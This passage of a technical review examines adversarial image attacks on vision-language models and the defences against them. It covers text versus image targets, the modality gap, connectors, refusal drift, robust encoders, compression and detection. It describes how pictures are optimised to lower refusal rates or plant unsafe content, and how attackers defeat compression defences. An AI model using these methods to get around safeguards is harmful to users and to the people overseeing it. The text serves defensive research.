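Despite the conflicts, text and image targets worked better together than separately. Huang and colleagues tested the combination on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with images optimised on three CLIP models at once. The scores again measure how similar the answers were to the target captions, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Target | Similarity score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
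| Text only | 55.39 | 74% |
| Image only | 56.67 | 82% |
| Simple combination | 58.95 | 92% |

They conclude, reasonably, that text provides information that the picture doesn't, since the caption specifies what matters in the picture. But a second target of any kind might help by making the optimisation depend less on the peculiarities of the first. A comparison using two different pictures of the same caption as targets would show how much of the improvement is specific to text.

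The small gap between text and images is the more surprising result. The difference in similarity is only 1.28 points. The difference in success rate, 82% versus 74%, looks larger, but every rate that Huang and colleagues report is an even whole number, which suggests that they calculated the rates on 50 photographs. If so, the difference is four photographs.

Changes to the rest of the method made a much larger difference than the choice of target. When Huang and colleagues ran Zhao and colleagues' earlier method on GPT-4o with one CLIP model at a time, it scored about 36, roughly 20 points below the newer method with either target in the table. The newer method uses several encoders but also differs in other ways, so not all of the improvement comes from the additional encoders. With the same improved method, a text target can do almost as well as an image target.

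### A test in which text targets do better

Text targets work better than image targets in some tests. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model such as ImageBind would match an altered image to a chosen text. This is a search or classification task within the shared embedding space, and the model does not write an answer. Text targets had a high success rate, while image targets performed poorly.

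The results are consistent once we account for what the tested model compares. A text search returns the image whose embedding is closest to the query's, and direct alignment optimises that closeness. An image that closely matches a picture of the text is only about as close to the query as that picture is, so many genuine pictures can compete with it. A chatbot doesn't rank images by their closeness to a sentence, so direct alignment loses its advantage there.

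An image optimised to match a text target can depend too heavily on one wording, as well as on one encoder. Within a single model, an image optimised for "A photo of an elephant" ranked first in a search for that phrase but much lower in a search for "A walking elephant". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that an image very close to one sentence will match others with a similar meaning only if that sentence is typical of them.

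The embeddings of these images were also far from those of ordinary images. Four simple tests for unusual embeddings almost always ranked the altered images as more unusual than all 100 ordinary examples they were compared with. A theorem connects this to the modality gap. If an embedding has to stay within a certain average distance of ordinary images, and that distance is too short to reach the centre of a group of texts, then a longer gap vector keeps the embedding further from those texts.

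The theorem treats the embedding as a point that can move freely, and doesn't account for which points an image can reach or how another model would respond. It explains why closeness to text conflicts with closeness to ordinary images, but it doesn't show that leaving the region of ordinary image embeddings causes poor transfer.

### Explanations that are hard to separate

The modality gap could make transfer harder because an image whose embedding matches that of a text is unlike the images on which other models trained. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) found that, for harmful content, targets taken from text were much less effective than targets taken from images, and speculated that the gap was the cause. In 2026, Cisco used text targets directly with several embedding models and had some effect on other models. This suggests that the gap does not make transfer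 impossible, although the images already contained written words.

The GPT-4o results with ordinary captions also show that the gap alone doesn't explain why image targets carry over better. The text target scored almost as well as the image target, even though it required crossing from images to text in all three of Huang and colleagues' CLIP models.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the optimisation overfits, exploiting peculiarities of the known encoder that other models don't share. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen. They altered images and captions so that a model would no longer match them. Changing the captions a second time strengthened the attack on the known model, ALBEF, lowering the average similarity from -0.083 to -0.093. But the attack succeeded less often on CLIP, where the share of images that no longer had a correct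 caption ranked first fell from 35.7% to 32.4%.

So greater success on the known model came with less success on another. This is only indirect evidence about text targets, because the aim was to separate images from captions, and the extra step changed the captions, not the images. Still, it shows why we can't predict how another model will behave from a similarity of 0.57 in CLIP.

The modality gap may also cause the overfitting. This would happen if the easiest way to reach a text embedding is to move along a direction specific to one encoder. Using several encoders would then favour changes that work in all of them. The near tie on GPT-4o is consistent with this, but also with overfitting unrelated to the gap.

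Weak text representations are a less likely explanation for the caption results. CLIP's text encoder often loses word order and negation, as the bag-of-words tests show, but COCO captions are short descriptions like those it was trained on. The scoring method also uses CLIP's text encoders, so an answer that lost a distinction these encoders barely represent would score almost as well. Lost meaning could therefore be a serious problem for instructions even if it explains little of the difference in these scores.

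Ren and colleagues point out that even captions can contain words for things the picture doesn't show. In their example, the caption describes a dog playing with a ball under the guidance of its owner, but the picture shows only the dog and the ball. A target taken from the text includes the owner, but an image made from the caption may leave the owner out or add a visible person. Making the image therefore changes the target's content as well as moving it from text embeddings to image embeddings.

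The richer detail in a picture, such as shapes, textures and the arrangement of objects, might also help. It gives the optimisation more to reproduce, and another image encoder may respond to some of the same features. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why image targets usually do better. But they also attribute the cityscape in the luggage cart example to visual detail, so more detail could improve or worsen transfer depending on whether it belongs to the intended subject.

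Replacing a text target with a picture changes several things at once. The new target comes from a different encoder, lies on the other side of the gap, contains more visual detail and may omit part of the sentence. An unrelated photograph's embedding also starts much closer to a picture's embedding than to a caption's, so the two tasks may not be equally hard under the same limit on pixel changes.

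One way to isolate the offset would be to shift a generated picture's embedding by the gap vector into the text region. This would change the target's position but keep the differences between pictures. If images optimised towards the shifted embedding transferred as poorly as those with text targets, the offset would be a likely cause. If they still transferred well, the explanation would have to be what the picture's embedding contains.

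## Whole systems and tested defences

LLaVA's language model receives patch features rather than CLIP's final embedding, so a picture can match an instruction almost perfectly in CLIP's space without affecting the language model as the instruction would. The picture's effect depends partly on the connector.

### What the connector learns

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe how developers usually train a connector. The image encoder and the language model stay fixed, and the connector $f_W$ learns to minimise

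$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log P\big(\text{caption} \mid f_W(H)\big)$$

where $H$ stands for the patch features and $f_W(H)$ for the vectors that the connector makes from them. The loss falls as the language model becomes more likely to write the right caption. Nothing in it compares an image vector with the vector of a word, so the connector can put image vectors anywhere the language model can use them.

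LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA that many safety studies use, receives 576 of these vectors for each picture. Direct alignment controls only CLIP's final embedding, a single vector.

Aligning an image with a text can affect a chatbot's answers when the chatbot is built differently. PandaGPT takes ImageBind's shared embedding as its input. Zhang, Jha and colleagues aligned thermal photographs with a sentence about an armed criminal and asked PandaGPT what the pictures contained. Another language model classified about two thirds of the answers as describing something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered photographs.

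### Image vectors inside the language model

Image vectors can be very different from text vectors and still be useful. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an existing image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only the connector, which has about 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about pictures, accuracy was 42.3% without the pictures and 56.8% with them. Yet the average image vector entering the language model had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the average text vector.

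The similarity between the two averages rose through the language model's layers, to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. Like the gap vector, this measure uses only averages, so it doesn't show that a picture ends up near the sentence that describes it.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether the language model has to work out what a picture shows or receives that information from the connector. One common method compares each layer's vectors with the word vectors that the model uses for its output. By this measure, the part of a picture showing a dog on grass first matched "grass", and matched "dog" only in the middle layers. A second method, which also estimates how the remaining layers will transform each vector, detected "dog" by layer 12. A simple classifier could already separate objects from background almost perfectly using the connector's output.

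The information therefore seems to be present from the start, but in directions that don't match the model's words. Koishigarina and colleagues similarly found that CLIP's image and text embeddings encode the same attributes in different directions. The classifier is weaker evidence than the second method, because separating an object from its background is easier than naming it.

Image vectors also change less than text vectors as they pass through the model. *LatentLens* (2026) compared each vector with its starting value. For text, the similarity was often below 0.4 by the fourth layer, while for images it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. Image vectors entering the model were most like text vectors from later layers, probably because the image encoder had already done much of the processing.

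In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that the language model processes the text first and draws on the image late. In PaliGemma, which has 18 layers, they replaced vectors in the last three layers with earlier versions of the same vectors. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how much this changed the model's next-word prediction. The divergence was 0.20 when they replaced the image vectors and 34.23 when they replaced the text vectors.

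This comparison exaggerates the difference. The model predicts its next word from one of the text vectors, so replacing that vector just before the prediction is bound to disrupt it severely. The image vectors can affect the prediction only through the few remaining layers. When Shanbhag and colleagues replaced image vectors in the middle layers instead, the divergence was 0.89, which is still fairly small.

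*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that the gap also depends on the model's design. Image vectors gradually approach the text vectors when they enter the model alongside the words, but the two groups stay apart throughout when the model adds image features separately at each layer. The evidence is a projection onto three dimensions, which can show a broad separation but not whether matching content lies close together.

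Even an ordinary picture does not fully replace a word. When *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of the same concepts, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and by around 20 with more. Lengthening the input alone changed accuracy by at most one point. *TokenSwap* calls the loss from using pictures a modality gap, but it is a difference in performance, not a distance between embeddings.

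### Refusals learned from text

The same weakness affects refusals. *MMAligner* (2026) presented unsafe requests to models, once as text alone and once with part of the request in a picture. With the picture, the average refusal rate of four open models fell from 57.5% to 25.9%, and the rates of two commercial models fell from 83.0% to 57.0% and from 69.0% to 46.9%.

One possible explanation is that the version with a picture expresses the harmful intent less clearly. *MMAligner* used two other models to check whether both versions of a request had the same intent. The intent matched for 97% of the unsafe requests according to one model and 98% according to the other. But a judge that sees both versions has an easier task than a model that sees only the picture version, so the intent of some requests may still have been harder to recognise.

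In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation. They examined the language model's hidden state, its internal vector, at the last position of the input. They calculated a refusal direction $r$ from harmful text requests by taking the average state when the model refused and subtracting the average when it complied. They then took the average difference in hidden state between text requests and equivalents that used pictures, sound or video, and removed any part that lay along $r$ to get a drift vector $g$.

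In all three models they tested, refused and answered requests became harder to tell apart along $r$ as the drift increased, and the model complied with more harmful requests. To test whether the drift was a cause, Guo and colleagues subtracted some of it from the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - \lambda g$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $g$ is at right angles to $r$, the subtraction doesn't itself move the state towards refusal. Even so, the models generally refused more harmful requests. The later layers moved harmful inputs towards refusal and had much less effect on harmless ones. Too strong a correction damaged the models' general abilities, so Guo and colleagues developed a version that adapts to each input. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on two benchmarks:

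| Model | Omni-SafetyBench images, before | After | MM-SafetyBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% | 17.1% | 76.8% | 14.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% | 30.6% | 69.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% | 48.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the drift changed the behaviour. But Guo and colleagues estimated the drift from other examples in Omni-SafetyBench, and MiniCPM-o-4.5 barely improved on MM-SafetyBench, so a correction learned from one kind of input may not work on another. The drift also includes every consistent difference between the two versions of a request, such as their length and layout, so it isn't simply the same thing as CLIP's modality gap.

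*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is more local. In Qwen2-VL, the visual signs of danger didn't reach the region that the language model associates with unsafe content, and they weakened from layer to layer. Adjusting 0.5% to 1% of the image vectors produced an effective defence.

### Training the connector to narrow the gap

Yang and colleagues studied whether models with a larger gap between image and text vectors are less safe. Their measure compares the average and spread of the image vectors with those of the text vectors in every layer of the language model. Across the models they tested, the gap correlated at 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts, each paired with a related picture. When they measured the gap after the connector's first stage of training, the correlation was 0.78.

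These correlations are weak evidence because Yang and colleagues include only five models. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models were also trained differently, which could affect both the gap and safety.

Yang and colleagues then changed the gap directly by adding a penalty to the connector's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a - t_b\|^2$$

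where $v_a$ are the $m$ vectors of a picture and $t_b$ are the $n$ word vectors of its caption. The average share of unsafe answers fell in all three models:

| Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.4% | 44.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 39.5% | 30.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4% | 30.1% |

The MiniGPT-4 figures cover fewer tests because that model couldn't follow the instructions in the others. LLaVA's underlying language model gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the requests in text form. The penalty therefore removed only about 15% of the safety loss in LLaVA. LLaVA's average score on general tests fell from 49.6 to 48.5.

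The benefit in LLaVA also depended on the kind of picture. With harmful prompts and related photographs, unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, a benchmark whose pictures contain the request as text, they fell only from 59.0% to 58.8%.

Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as matching images and text in fine detail, but it doesn't do that. For a single image vector, averaging over the words gives

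$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a - t_b\|^2 = \|v_a - \bar{t}\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|t_b - \bar{t}\|^2$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average word vector of the caption. The last term doesn't depend on the picture. The penalty therefore pulls every image vector towards the same average, whether its patch shows the dog or the grass. This reduces the common offset between pictures and text, but does nothing to match a patch with the right word.

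The penalty may also work partly by shortening the image vectors. Before Yang and colleagues added it, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from word vectors as word vectors were from each other, which suggests that the image vectors were much longer than the word vectors. Bringing them closer to the word vectors would then change their length as well as their direction.

### Image encoders that resist small changes

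A robust image encoder limits how far small pixel changes can move an embedding. Developers usually produce one by adversarial training, in which they repeatedly alter the training images to cause errors and teach the encoder to handle the altered images correctly.

FARE, one such method, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that it gives an altered picture nearly the same features that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Because the features stay close to CLIP's, the new encoder can replace the old one in a finished chatbot without further training.

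Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add a second requirement, that the altered picture's embedding be closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They argue that matching the original features alone leaves the encoder vulnerable to attacks on the relation between images and text. Their encoder outperformed earlier methods at classification, captioning and answering questions. In one example, LLaVA with their encoder correctly identified an altered picture of a Ferris wheel, but with FARE's encoder it called the picture a bus.

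Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They tested encoders that had learned from altered pictures and captions on a much larger scale, without this constraint. The table shows LLaVA's results under a strong attack that tried to spoil its answers. Captions have CIDEr scores, and the scores for questions are percentages of correct answers:

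| Image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The large-scale encoder was much more robust than FARE and lost less performance on ordinary pictures. It is the same size as CLIP's encoder, so this advantage must come from its training. The attack still reduced its captioning score by more than half.

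Adversarially training the chatbot helped only when the image encoder was already robust. With CLIP's ordinary encoder, it lowered the captioning score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack still fell to zero. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for image features that change so easily.

Malik and colleagues also ran a smaller test of targeted attacks, using 25 photographs with three target captions each. The attacks succeeded almost every time against CLIP's ordinary encoder, and usually against FARE when larger pixel changes were allowed. The large-scale robust encoder resisted most of these attacks.

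Robust encoders also complement the connector penalty. In LLaVA, Yang and colleagues reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 43.9% with a robust encoder alone, and to 33.6% with both. The combined reduction of 16.8 points is larger than the sum of the reductions from the encoder alone (6.5) and the penalty alone (5.6). The two methods address different problems, since the encoder limits how far small changes can move the image features and the penalty brings ordinary image features closer to text.

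### Compression and random noise

A simpler defence is to process the picture before it reaches the encoder. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the pattern an attacker adds. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues compressed their altered photographs, the share that received the attacker's label fell from 100% to 5% in ImageBind and to 27% in AudioCLIP. In ImageBind, the average similarity to the target text fell from 0.77 to 0.17.

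This protection mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for compression when altering the photographs. After compression, ImageBind mislabelled 88% of the new photographs and AudioCLIP mislabelled 94%. However, the new photographs were less similar to their targets, with an average similarity of about 0.40 in ImageBind.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues also tried to detect altered photographs by comparing each photograph with slightly changed copies of it, such as blurred or mirrored ones. In ImageBind, the average similarity between a photograph and its copies was 0.88 for unaltered photographs and 0.37 for altered ones. For photographs altered to withstand compression, the average was 0.78, close enough that their range of scores overlapped with that of unaltered photographs. Making them resistant to compression had evidently also made them more stable under other changes.

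Random noise can have a similar effect to compression. Malik and colleagues added noise to pictures before passing them to LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. The noise raised the similarity between an altered picture's features and the original's from 0.53 to 0.71. It also improved LLaVA's performance on altered pictures from almost nothing to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on ordinary pictures.

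The benefit remained when the attack averaged over many noisy versions of a picture, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only when the attacker doesn't know how the system processes its inputs.

### Correcting text-specific features

Yan and colleagues tested a defence based on the features that respond mainly to text. They started with 50 pictures that carried harmful content and got LLaVA-1.5 to give a harmful answer 73.26% of the time. They then adjusted each picture so that selected features of its CLIP embedding matched those of a harmless picture. Each version of the defence used the same number of features:

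| Features corrected | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.26% |
| Image-specific | 62.71% |
| Random | 54.28% |
| Shared by both modalities | 35.44% |
| Text-specific | 24.89% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the harmful meaning lies mainly in the text-specific features. The comparison with random features supports this, because a difference of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance even with only 50 pictures. The difference between image-specific and random features is too small for a firm conclusion.

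Yan and colleagues corrected an embedding that LLaVA doesn't use, but they did so by changing the picture's pixels, which also changes the patch features LLaVA receives. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP's final embedding and these features are related, though closeness in one doesn't guarantee the same meaning in the other.

If the method were used as a practical defence, a system that doesn't know which pictures are harmful would have to correct all of them. This would also pull ordinary pictures towards the chosen harmless one, and the attack success rates don't measure how much useful content would remain.

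### High similarity as a warning sign

Since directly aligned pictures match their target text much better than real pictures do, a system could treat an unusually high similarity as suspicious.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired harmful written requests with pictures altered to make the chatbot comply. For a given request, the altered picture almost always had a higher similarity to the text than an ordinary picture did. But similarity varied so much between requests that no single threshold separated altered pictures from ordinary ones well.

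Xu and colleagues got better results by removing noise from each picture and measuring how far its similarity to the request fell. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary pictures would pass, and the method detected about 80% of the altered ones. The 800 test cases combined 160 requests with what appear to be only five altered pictures, so the detection rate could be quite different for other pictures.

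The false alarms would also be a problem in a widely used chatbot. If one picture in 10,000 were altered, a system that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pictures would produce about 500 false alarms for each altered picture.

These attacks included a written request that the system could compare with the picture. When the picture alone represents the instruction, the defender doesn't know which text to check. The defender could instead compare the picture with the centre of all text embeddings, although this idea is inferred from measured averages and is not a tested defence. In ImageBind, a typical caption is about 62 degrees from that centre, and a directly aligned photograph was about 17 degrees from its target. Such a photograph would then be at most 79 degrees from the centre, which is a similarity of at least 0.19. The similarity for an ordinary picture would average about 0.02.

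This check would still miss attacks that don't need high similarity, such as the altered photographs that fooled ImageBind at a similarity of only 0.26. Zhang, Jha and colleagues made them without access to the model's weights and stopped as soon as the model chose the wrong label. On Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon, 42% of attempts succeeded. The average similarity across all attempts, including failed ones, was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs.

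Indirect alignment would probably weaken the warning sign further, because it moves a photograph towards a picture of the text instead of the text. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, indirectly aligned photographs were on average no closer to the chosen caption than generated pictures of it. A threshold low enough to catch many of the altered photographs would therefore also flag many genuine illustrations. This is an inference from the averages, since Zhao and colleagues did not test a detector.

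A defender could instead compare what two different models recognise in the picture, because a model that the attacker didn't use often still recognises the original content of an altered photograph. This check wouldn't depend on whether the target was a text or another picture. Attackers can respond by optimising for several encoders at once. Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered photographs using two public CLIP models. ImageBind then gave these photographs the target label 100% of the time, and a version of AudioCLIP did so 90% of the time. ImageBind and AudioCLIP both derive from CLIP, so a comparison with an unrelated image encoder might still reveal the change.
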